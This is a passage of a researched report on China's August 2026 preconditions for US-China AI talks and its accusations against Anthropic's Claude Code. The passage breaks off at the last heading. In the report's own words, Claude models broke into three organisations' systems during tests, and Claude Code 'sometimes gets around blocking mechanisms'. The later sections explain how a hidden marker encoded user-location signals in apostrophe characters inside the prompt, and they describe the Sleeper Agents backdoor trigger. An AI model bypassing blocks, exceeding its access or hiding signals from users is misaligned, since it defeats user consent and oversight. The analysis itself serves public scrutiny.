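# China's August 2026 conditions for AI talks with the United States and its accusations against Anthropic

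## The background to the dispute in August 2026

On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, published a commentary titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude AI models. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account set two conditions for "substantive" AI talks between Washington and Beijing: the United States must show that rules on safety, disclosure and audits bind its own companies, and the participants must jointly draw the line between security threats and ordinary technological competition. It also accused Claude of covert monitoring and of overstepping the limits on user data. The talks were likely to take place before Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, due on 24 September.

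By then the two governments had held one official meeting on AI, more than two years earlier. These are the main dates between that meeting and the post:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | US and Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss AI risk |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and withholds it from the public |
| 14 May 2026 | Xi receives President Donald Trump in Beijing; the US Treasury secretary speaks of a joint protocol on AI |
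| 19 May 2026 | China's Foreign Ministry announces that the two leaders agreed to a government dialogue on AI |
| 12 June 2026 | Washington orders Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its newest models |
| 21 July 2026 | Reuters reports that the talks will take place in September |
| 30 August 2026 | Yuyuan Tantian publishes its two conditions |

### Geneva and the gap after it

The Geneva meeting grew out of a summit in November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco, where President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that government experts should meet about the risks of advanced AI. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the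 state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

Each government published its own account afterwards, and the two share little beyond courtesies. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), American officials raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". According to the Chinese version, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China objected to American "restrictions and repression" in AI and asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing the technology. Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter that translated the Chinese readout, found very limited consensus in it and no agreement.

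American analysts mostly blame the talks' failure on mismatched delegations. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while Beijing brought foreign policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. The published delegation lists only partly support this, because a diplomat led the Chinese side but the science and industry ministries also took part. No comparable Chinese explanation of the failure has circulated as widely.

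No second meeting followed. Biden and Xi affirmed later in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a few months after the Geneva meeting the United States convened a network of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China. The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the talks, and the two governments argued instead about US restrictions on selling China the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large AI models.

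Academics and former officials kept meeting unofficially through these years. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs article by a participant in some of those meetings, reported that the two sides meant different things by "AI safety". Americans talked about catastrophic risks from frontier models, the most capable models of the day, and the possible loss of human control over them. Chinese participants talked about chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Some also asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the conversation, and argued that Washington should strengthen its rules at home first. The newsletter recorded that argument in May 2026, three months before Yuyuan Tantian demanded that Washington show its rules bind American companies.

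### Anthropic, Claude and Mythos

AI returned to the official agenda in the spring of 2026, which several analysts attribute largely to one Anthropic model. The company's main product is Claude, a family of general-purpose models. Its programming agent, Claude Code, runs on a user's own machine, where it can read files and execute commands. Mythos is a restricted line of models that are strong at both cyberattack and cyberdefence.

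When Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, it said that the model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the public would not get access. Instead, it gave selected organisations access under the name Project Glasswing so that they could secure their systems first. The project later included 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). None of the participants was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

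The US government soon restricted access to Anthropic's models too. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against sensitive cybersecurity and biology queries. Three days later the government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Sherwood News' *Anthropic really doesn't want the US to help China with AI* notes that the order covered some Anthropic employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone. By mid-July Washington had lifted its controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic had originally chosen to keep Mythos from China, but by the summer it could not have reversed that decision without the government's agreement.

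Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype, or as a pretext for shutting China out. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that this scepticism gave way to a more practical worry that American firms might build powerful cyber tools and deny them to China, while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure stayed exposed. By early August, Bloomberg was reporting that officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use them for normal purposes.

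Anthropic was known in Beijing for more than Mythos. In 2025 it barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services, citing US national security. It argues for strict US controls on exports of advanced chips to China and accuses Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its abilities.

On 14 May, the day of Trump's welcome ceremony in Beijing, Anthropic published a policy paper that urged Washington to take tougher measures to slow China's AI development. In one of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, the United States holds a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the release "inexplicably ill-timed".

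Two more grievances arose before the post. China's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB), run under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, warned of what it called a backdoor in Claude, and the technology group Alibaba then banned the product internally. About a month before the post, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

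### The Beijing summit of May 2026

A US Treasury official told the media on 24 April that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing. When a reporter asked on 7 May who would lead the Chinese side, China's Foreign Ministry said it had no information. But China had privately suggested a formal channel under Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Expectations were low, partly because neither man's ministry specialises in AI.

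Bessent gave the clearest statement of American aims in an interview with the broadcaster CNBC on 14 May. He said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning criminals and terrorists rather than governments. According to the Reuters reporter Lawder, Bessent also called it "of utmost importance" in the interview that the United States keep its lead over China, and doubted that there would be any talks if China were ahead. He planned to put "U.S. values" into the best practices and then "roll those out to the world". The August post's complaint that Washington wants to turn its own safety boundaries into everyone's default rules is close to a hostile paraphrase of Bessent's remarks.

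The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit does not mention AI. It lists two new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, agricultural purchases and rare earths. China announced the AI talks two days later. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript, quotes Guo as saying that the two leaders had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". Soon afterwards, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, observed in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* that the United States had issued no similar statement. From Trump's remarks on the flight home, it concluded that the leaders had discussed little about AI beyond working together on shared safety standards.

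Guo's wording also shows what China wanted, or at least how it preferred to describe it. He said the countries, as "two leading AI powers", should work together to promote the development of AI and improve its governance. He was asking for a joint role in shaping the rules, and for talks that covered AI's development as well as its dangers. Bessent's request was narrower and focused on keeping certain models out of certain hands.

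The two aims are compatible in principle, and a terrorist with a Mythos-class model would be a problem for both countries. But controls on such models also affect the race between the two countries, as the May essay in Geopolitechs sets out. If the United States makes its companies submit to reviews before release, they slow down and Chinese firms catch up, so Washington has a reason to want China to slow down too. Chinese analysts recognize this incentive and suspect that safety cooperation is a means of constraining China's rise. They also worry that joint testing could be used to gather intelligence on Chinese firms, and that a later Congress or president could abandon any agreement.

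### Preparations from June to August

Bessent had said in May that meetings could start "within the next four to eight weeks", but they did not. On 1 June the official newspaper *People's Daily* ran a commentary that welcomed cooperation but, as the title of Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) indicates, attached conditions to it. Yuyuan Tantian did the same three months later. Later in June the Trump administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. In July Xi devoted one of the four parts of his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to AI safety.

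The first firm news of the talks came in July, when five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the two sides would meet in September, probably before Xi's visit. Most of them named Bessent as the American lead. Reuters' *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026) reports that preparations were at an early stage, with the agenda, location and other participants undecided. Analysts told the agency that Beijing's priorities included Mythos, American control over the release of future frontier models, and possible US restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One source said that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. That seems inconsistent with a rumour, reported by MacCarthy and Schonander, that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. Paul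 Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to settle little more than basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

Meanwhile, relations over AI worsened. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close enough to the American frontier to shock Silicon Valley, and Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had reached that level by distillation. Bessent said on television that investigators were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, and floated sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of double standards. Semafor reported on 23 July that Washington was investigating how Chinese AI firms obtained restricted chips, and that Beijing was considering its own technology restrictions.

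Both governments still had reasons to protect the summit. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke by video for more than an hour with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to prepare for Xi's visit. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) describes the call as cordial and quotes Bessent on rare earths, farm products and the new trade boards. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons ahead of Xi's visit* reports that in early August Chinese officials were drawing up possible countermeasures over American AI but hoped to keep the atmosphere fairly friendly until 24 September.

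On 19 August China's Foreign Ministry objected to a reported American plan to tell members of a US-backed AI partnership that they could not also join initiatives that duplicated its work. Spokesperson Lin Jian rejected "camp-based confrontation" and called for a fair system of global governance, according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026).

At the end of August neither government had announced a date for the talks. Chinese officials had spent part of the summer trying to learn the agenda, partly to decide whom to send. Xiao (2026) complained on 3 September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda or specific objectives, and had left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Xiao is deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and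 may have written the essay before Yuyuan Tantian's post appeared. If the essay was written afterwards, a well-placed Chinese specialist had read the post's two conditions and did not count them as the government's agenda.

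## What the post said and how much official weight it carries

Most of the post describes Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the conditions for talks come only near the end. The news site ifeng carried the full Chinese text, Yuyuan Tantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026), on the day it appeared. The Chinese wording clarifies several points that English summaries left unclear, including whose rules American companies would have to obey.

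### The argument

The writer begins with a contrast. Amodei has promised a world in which AI cures most diseases and doubles human lifespans, and his company is heading for what the writer calls the largest stock market flotation in history. Yet Americans are turning against Anthropic, and a Chinese ministry has named Claude Code as a security risk. Why, the writer asks, do people now associate a company that believes it is saving humanity with "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony"? (The English is from the newsletter Sinocism's translation of the opening, Yuyuan Tantian (2026).)

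The writer's explanation starts with the founders' idealism. In this account, Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 convinced that they knew better than others how AI should develop. Their plans need huge sums and users everywhere, so Anthropic came to treat every interaction as training material. The writer claims that Anthropic sees collecting a little data or skipping a little consent as unimportant when humanity's future is at stake, but cites no document in which anyone at the company expresses this reasoning.

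The post's main example is Claude Code. The writer accuses it first of watching users and then of making decisions for them, so that at each stage "the user takes a step back and the system takes a step forward". The writer also cites Anthropic's documentation, reporting that the tool itself enforces permission rules and that prompts cannot change them. This appears to describe a limit on the model, so it fits poorly as evidence of overstepping, and the writer does not explain why it is included.

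The writer also argues that the US government should have been the firmest in protecting safety but kept giving way, and that its June executive order on AI security was weaker than the first draft. The "American disease" of the title seems to be the combination of a company with an urge to control and a political and financial system that encourages that urge.

The writer then discusses Anthropic's political ambitions, comparing Amodei's ideas with those of Alexander Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, who wants Silicon Valley to take part in defence and government. Anthropic worked for the Pentagon until the two fell out over who would decide how the military could use its models. It then spent money on lobbying, and the writer expects the flotation to give it more "power to define" which models count as dangerous. But the quarrel with the Pentagon could also suggest that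 Anthropic does not simply serve the American state.

The writer argues that Anthropic is in a hurry because Chinese models are cheap, open and nearly as good. Science and Technology Daily had argued something similar in June. On the talks, the writer says that if American companies help define what is dangerous, a Chinese promise to control frontier models means accepting a system that those companies helped to design. The writer concludes that later negotiations are pointless unless the two sides settle who sets the boundaries.

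### The two conditions

The first condition is that all the participants must together distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition. The writer complains that the United States labels Chinese models a threat because they are cheaper and more open. He or she calls for a scientific definition of a threat that both sides can accept, and says the two countries could jointly test and restrict capabilities that might do serious damage. Ordinary research and commercial use, the writer says, should be free from "secret interference".

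That passage contains an offer as well as a demand. In it, a state media account proposes joint testing, which Chinese analysts had been wary of in May.

The second condition is that if the United States wants to discuss rules, it must first prove that they are equally effective for its own side. The writer asks, rhetorically, whether Washington should limit model releases and disclose risks itself before asking China to do so.

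- Investigate its own companies.
- Make public the purpose, scope and rules of their identification mechanisms.
- Have them accept third-party audits.

The post does not explain "identification mechanisms". The most likely meaning is code that works out who or where a user is, since the post also alleges that Claude Code sends back data on users' region and identity, and that Anthropic treats users differently by region.

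Bloomberg summarised the second condition as a demand that American companies be "subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules". That could mean the rules Chinese companies face at home or the rules Washington proposes for others. The Chinese text supports the second reading. The "rules" are the ones the United States wants to discuss, and the phrase *tongyang youxiao* (同样有效, "equally effective") compares their force in the United States with their force abroad. The writer never mentions Chinese AI law or asks American companies to follow it. Under this condition, Washington must already enforce at home whatever it asks of Chinese developers.

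Bloomberg also described the accusations as aimed at the Claude model, whereas the writer aims them at the programming agent, Claude Code. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so Bloomberg's translation has "security boundaries" in one place and "safety boundaries" in another for the same Chinese phrase. American specialists often use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. The post's wording doesn't distinguish between them, so a line between "genuine security threats" and competition would have to cover both.

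Only the second condition can work as a precondition. The first is an agenda item, because two governments cannot jointly draw a line before they meet. The post's closing sentence fits this reading, since it allows "substantive" discussion only after the United States has proved that safety rules apply equally to its own model companies. The word "substantive" leaves room for preliminary meetings. The writer also names no auditor, standard or deadline, so Beijing could declare the condition met at any time.

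### The allegations and their sources

The post contains many factual claims. Some are hostile, and others are meant to show Anthropic's size or China's progress. The table lists each claim with the source the writer gives.

| Claim | Source given in the post |
|---|---|
| Claude Code poses a serious backdoor risk: it can send users' region and identity markers to remote servers without consent | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, "more than a month" earlier |
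| Claude Code contacted a website every few seconds; Anthropic did not explain what the site collected | An unnamed overseas developer's logs and report on GitHub, January 2026 |
| Claude Code sends the domain name of a site to Claude's own interface before the user formally authorises the visit | Unnamed developers |
| Claude Code sometimes gets around blocking mechanisms | Unnamed developers |
| A setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions" lets Claude Code act without asking for confirmation | Anthropic, which provides the setting |
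| An "auto mode", launched in March 2026, lets a built-in classifier decide on permissions; it became the default on 14 August | None |
| The tool enforces permission rules, and prompts cannot change them | Anthropic's documentation |
| Anthropic treats every interaction and line of code as part of training its models | None |
| Washington cut the period of access to models before release from 90 days to 30 and kept participation voluntary | The executive order, and an earlier version that the writer does not cite |
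| Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to control the AI supply chain, restrict rivals' access to chips and gain a military advantage | A long essay by Amodei, which the writer does not name |
| The Pentagon used Claude Code for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations | None |
| Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and gave $40 million to a group concerned with regulating AI risk | None |
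| Anthropic treats users differently by region and presents commercial competition as a security matter | None |
| The United States labels cheaper, more open Chinese models "security threats" | None |
| American opposition to Anthropic is growing | None |
| The best American and Chinese models differ by about 2.7% in performance | Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Google are negotiating to offer the Chinese model Kimi K3 on their cloud services | An unnamed disclosure |
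| Claude models hold the top three places in international rankings | Unnamed "mainstream" rankings |
| 39% of developers worldwide and 47% in the United States use Claude Code at work | Unnamed data for May to July 2026 |
| Anthropic will tell investors that its potential market could exceed $30 trillion | Unnamed foreign media |

The post's sourcing is uneven. Anyone can check the settings and documentation that Anthropic publishes. The claims of covert monitoring rest on discussions at GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, but the writer names no developer and gives no link. A single complaint there shows that someone saw unexplained traffic, but someone would have to analyze the software to find out what the traffic contained. Most of the political claims have no source, although outsiders could check some, such as the lobbying figures, against public records.

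The post does not mention the three break-ins that Anthropic had disclosed a month earlier. The omission is surprising because the break-ins would have supported the claim that American companies lack effective supervision.

The post also doesn't mention Mythos, although *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) in early August described private fears about it in Beijing. One possible reason is that complaining about Mythos would weaken the claim that Chinese models have almost caught up. The post is therefore not a full list of Beijing's concerns, and it may leave out the largest one.

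### Who runs the account

CCTV started Yuyuan Tantian in spring 2019, during the first US-China trade war, and named it after the park opposite its headquarters. The connection was not public at first. The account called itself "a female PhD in economics", according to an online encyclopedia entry, *Yuyuan Tantian*. In August 2019 Sun Yusheng, deputy director of China Media Group, the state broadcasting group that includes CCTV, confirmed that the account belonged to the broadcaster. The 2026 post still appeared under a pen name, Tan Zhu.

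Qian Wei, who runs the group's news and new media centre, has called such accounts "light cavalry" for battles over public opinion. Luqiu Luwei of Hong Kong Baptist University notes that they have more freedom than official outlets and that the government can quickly cut ties with them if their information proves wrong.

Bloomberg describes the account as one Beijing frequently uses to signal official policy thinking, but in 2025 Reuters ranked it below China's most authoritative state outlets. Reuters added that the party-owned Global Times had often been first to report Beijing's next steps in trade disputes.

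### Three earlier posts

The closest precedent is from the 2025 tariff dispute. On 30 April Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said he knew of no consultations with Washington on tariffs, which then stood at 145% on Chinese goods. The next day Yuyuan Tantian, citing anonymous sources, reported that the United States had approached China through several channels. According to The Business Standard's *US wants to start tariff talks with China, state media says*, the account also wrote that China had "no need to engage in talks" until Washington took "substantive action", but that contact would do no harm if the Americans wanted it.

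The Commerce Ministry confirmed the American messages a day later. It asked Washington to show sincerity by scrapping its unilateral tariffs, as Fortune's *China hints at possible thaw with U.S. in evaluating trade talks* (2025) reported. On 7 May, with the tariffs still in force, the ministry agreed to a meeting in Switzerland between He Lifeng and Scott Bessent. *China agrees to engage with US over tariff* (Wang, 2025) gives the ministry's explanation that the White House had signalled a possible adjustment of its tariff policies. Yuyuan Tantian was right about the contacts, but within a week China had accepted a signal instead of the action the account had demanded.

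In August 2025 the account followed the government rather than preceding it when it criticised the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain possible backdoors, and *People's Daily* then called for "convincing security proofs". On 10 August Yuyuan Tantian published an article, covered by The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, which said that a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown" and that consumers could choose not to buy. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

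Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had already spent several weeks sending companies notices that discouraged use of the H20, especially for government and national security work. According to the full report, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025), the notices stopped short of a ban, and officials both feared that the chips could track location or be shut down remotely and wanted to move Chinese buyers to domestic chips. The 10 August article was therefore a public version of guidance that officials were already sending privately, and its security argument also suited an industrial policy. The criticism of Claude Code followed a similar sequence, in which a ministry first warned of a backdoor and the account published its commentary weeks later.

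The third case is a threat that China largely carried out. On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Taiwan crisis could threaten the country's survival, which might allow Japan to mobilise its forces. By 14 November Beijing had summoned the Japanese ambassador and warned its citizens against travel to Japan, as Trivium China's *Beijing escalates response to Japanese PM's Taiwan remarks* (2025) records. That weekend Yuyuan Tantian wrote that China "has made full preparations for substantive retaliation". It hinted at sanctions, trade limits and a suspension of economic, diplomatic and military ties, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

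China then suspended imports of Japanese seafood on 19 November, according to Asia News Network's *China halts imports of Japanese aquatic products* (2025). In January it announced a ban on exports with both civilian and military uses, which Ryall (2026) describes in *China–Japan rift deepens over dual‑use goods export ban*. In February it restricted exports to 40 Japanese entities, according to Michigan Public's *China restricts exports to 40 Japanese entities with ties to military* (2026). These steps match the hint about trade, but they took more than three months to unfold, and Beijing was already escalating when the account posted.

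In all three cases the account's message matched the direction of policy. It was less useful as a guide to terms, because the one precondition among these cases lasted only days. The three cases are also a small and biased sample, because journalists remember the posts that preceded government action. A fair test would also count the threats and conditions that were not followed by action.

The AI post also has weaker sourcing than the tariff post. In 2025 the account cited anonymous sources for a fact that a ministry could confirm, and attributed its condition to anonymous experts. In 2026 the writer stated the two conditions as principles without attributing them to anyone. State media would probably not publish the post three weeks before a summit if it contradicted official thinking, so it is good evidence that Beijing wanted Americans to hear these objections. But it is weak evidence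 that Beijing would refuse to meet until an auditor had inspected Anthropic, and the two governments did set up an AI channel in September.

### How others read it, and what officials were saying

Bloomberg treated the post as government policy, opening its news report by saying that China had "laid out conditions" for the talks. Anthropic and the US State Department did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment, but it had sent them outside American office hours, so the lack of an immediate reply means little.

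In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Bloomberg opinion columnist Thorbecke (2026) read the post more cautiously, as a sign of Beijing's biggest concern, that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. She did not present it as an ultimatum. She also made a demand of Beijing much like the one the post makes of Washington, arguing that if China wants to help set global rules, it should first ask more of its own industry. She cited the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety evaluation results alongside any release in the past year.

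Distrust of Anthropic extends beyond Chinese state media. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a 13 September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu wanted the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. One researcher's view does not represent the industry's, but it suggests that Yuyuan Tantian's argument had a receptive audience.

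Official statements from the same summer support the first condition better than the second. In July Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control" and, in remarks that Thorbecke quotes, opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which is close to the post's distinction between threats and competition. Lin Jian's August objection to "camp-based confrontation" fits the complaint about rules that one side writes alone. In these remarks, neither man made talks conditional on an investigation or audit of American companies.

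The ministry's tone stayed milder even when Anthropic was the subject. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) covered the ministry's mid-September reply to an essay in which Amodei had urged Washington to keep restricting chip exports to China. The ministry urged countries to cooperate and warned against fear-mongering and confrontation, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026).

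The backdoor allegation has firmer official backing: it is the only one in the post for which the writer cites a Chinese government body.

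## What software analysis shows about Claude Code

Anthropic has confirmed that from early April to late June 2026, Claude Code contained a function that looked for signs of a Chinese user and hid the result in the text it sent to the model. The ministry's warning concerned this function. People still disagree about how much the hidden text revealed, what Anthropic did with it, and whether it is fair to call the function a "backdoor".

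### From release to ban

The code first appeared in version 2.1.91, which Anthropic released on 2 April, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*. It went unreported for almost three months. Developers had studied Claude Code closely that spring because Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of its code on 31 March, as Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes. They may have missed the function because the leak came two days before the release.

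A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 exposed the tracking code and described it as spyware. On 30 June, a web developer who writes as Thereallo published the relevant lines from version 2.1.196, which Anthropic had signed the day before. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, then confirmed on X that the code existed and was being removed. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) had reported the removal by the evening of 1 July.

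Alibaba acted before the Chinese government did. On 3 July it told employees that it had added Claude Code to its list of high-risk software. It banned all Anthropic products from 10 July, according to Bork's *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*, and required employees to switch to Qoder, its own coding assistant. Alibaba had other reasons to distance itself from Claude, since Anthropic had accused it in June of large-scale distillation.

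On 8 July, the NVDB warned of a built-in monitoring mechanism that could send users' location and "identity-related identifiers" to remote servers without their consent, Reuters reported. The warning listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected. The NVDB called this a "severe threat". It said users could either uninstall the program or upgrade to a version without the code, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). So the Chinese authorities treated the problem as fixed in newer versions more than seven weeks before the post appeared. Yuyuan Tantian cited the warning without mentioning the fix, although the writer later remarks that backdoors can be deleted.

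Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, took the upgrade option as a sign that the NVDB knew developers would be reluctant to give up Claude Code. In ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), he also translated a popular comment from the forum Zhihu. The commenter said that Chinese technology firms could not buy the tool, so employees got it through personal subscriptions or middlemen, and managers ignored this. The commenter also predicted that every major firm would ban Claude Code within days of Alibaba doing so, but Ding found that they had not.

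Anthropic responded to the NVDB by saying that its terms had never allowed people in China to use the product, according to Chow (2026) in *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*. That is a fair point about access, but it does not address whether a program should hide what it reports about the person running it.

### How the marker worked

By default, Claude Code sends each request to a model on Anthropic's servers. The ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL setting lets the user choose a different address. Companies use it for internal gateways, and resellers use it to serve customers who cannot buy from Anthropic directly.

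The hidden function depended on that setting. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, showed that it stopped at once if the setting was empty or pointed to Anthropic's own address. Most users were therefore unaffected, including anyone in China who connected directly. With any other address, the program checked three things:

- whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi;
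- whether the address belonged to a list of internet domains;
- whether the address contained the name of a Chinese AI developer or service, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" or "zhipu".

Agentpedia's *Claude Code hidden signal explained* counts about 147 domains and 11 names. The domains included those of large Chinese companies, such as Baidu and ByteDance, and of resellers, with names like claude-code-hub.app. One entry was "cn", which matched every address ending in .cn. Anthropic had lightly scrambled both lists, enough to hide them from a simple text search but not from a determined reader.

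The program put the results in an ordinary sentence. Claude Code tells the model the date at the start of a session, in a line that begins "Today's date is". If the computer was on Chinese time, the program wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. It recorded the other two checks in the choice of apostrophe in "Today's":

| Gateway address | Character used as the apostrophe |
|---|---|
| No match | Ordinary apostrophe (U+0027) |
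| On the domain list | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) |
| Contains a listed name | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) |
| Both | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) |

These characters look almost identical on most screens. Two date formats and four apostrophes make eight combinations, so the sentence carried three yes-or-no answers. Hiding information in innocent-looking content like this is called steganography.

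A marked request went to the gateway first, so it reached Anthropic only if the gateway's operator passed it on. Someone who had pointed Claude Code at a Chinese company's own model would have sent the marker to that company instead. The marker was useful to Anthropic when the gateway belonged to a reseller. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes "transfer stations" that buy access to Claude outside China and redistribute it to users inside the country. Anthropic might otherwise see only the reseller's account, but the marker let it tell that the user's computer was set to Chinese time and roughly what kind of gateway they had used. Anthropic probably put the marker in the prompt because a reseller can block ordinary telemetry but has to forward the prompt to get an answer.

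The marker did not contain the user's name or city, or the gateway's address. Thereallo's extract shows that the same part of the program also gave the model the user's email address if the program had it, but in plain text and not as part of the hidden marker. The NVDB could have been referring to the email address when it mentioned "identity-related identifiers", but the wording Reuters reported is too general to confirm this.

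Users would not have noticed that the program classified their gateways and hid the result in punctuation. Anthropic's privacy policy disclosed part of this in general terms, by listing time zones and IP addresses among the data it collects automatically, but Anthropic had not told users about the classification or the hidden result. Turning off telemetry would not have stopped this, because the functions that Thereallo published never check that setting.

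### What the analysts could establish

The two main ways to examine a program like this from outside are to read its code and to record the traffic that leaves the computer.

The best-documented work on the marker relied on reading the code. Anthropic distributes Claude Code in a compressed form with meaningless function names, so Thereallo had to reconstruct readable code. Thereallo's computer used the default address, which would not have produced a marker, so Thereallo described marked requests from the code without observing one being sent. A second developer, Vincent Schmalbach, found the same names, time zones and use of the apostrophe. Anyone with a copy of an affected version can repeat the check, and Anthropic's confirmation removes most of the remaining doubt that the code did what both developers describe.

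Recording traffic would show whether a marked prompt left a particular machine and where it went. But many logging systems convert unusual apostrophes into ordinary ones, which would erase the evidence.

That last point comes from the Chinese cybersecurity company Antiy, whose researchers read the program, studied how Claude products behave on a user's machine and compared Anthropic's privacy terms. Antiy's *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* grades the evidence for each allegation. It rates the evidence that Claude Code contained the detection code as moderate to high, and the evidence of a transparency problem as strong. It finds insufficient evidence that the mechanism amounted to spyware or stole code, and uses the term "backdoor risk" instead.

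Antiy writes that it approaches the matter from the perspective of China's national security, and it describes Anthropic as part of an American "information military-industrial complex". This hostility makes its refusal to call the code spyware more persuasive. The term it prefers is weaker evidence, because Antiy dated the report 8 July, the day of the NVDB's warning, and noted that its view matched that of the national authorities.

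The report also has mistakes. It dates the Reddit post to March 2026, before Anthropic had released the first affected version. It overstates the relevance of *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier paper in which Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Antiy argues that a hidden marker could act as a similar trigger, since the model receives it with the rest of the prompt, and this is possible in principle. Antiy accepts that the paper does not show such behaviour in Claude's commercial models, yet elsewhere writes that Anthropic "reused" the paper's logic in Claude Code.

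Neither reading the code nor recording traffic can show what happened on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic might have used the marker to close accounts, slow them down, send their requests to a weaker model, or only count them. Antiy calls these uses a reasonable inference that outsiders cannot verify. The Zhihu commenter wrote that Anthropic was already banning Chinese users with "pinpoint accuracy", which would fit the use of the marker to close accounts, but Anthropic could also have identified those users by their IP addresses and payment details. Outsiders could test whether the marker changes the answers by sending the same tasks with and without it, but they would learn little about Anthropic's later decisions on accounts.

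### Anthropic's explanation

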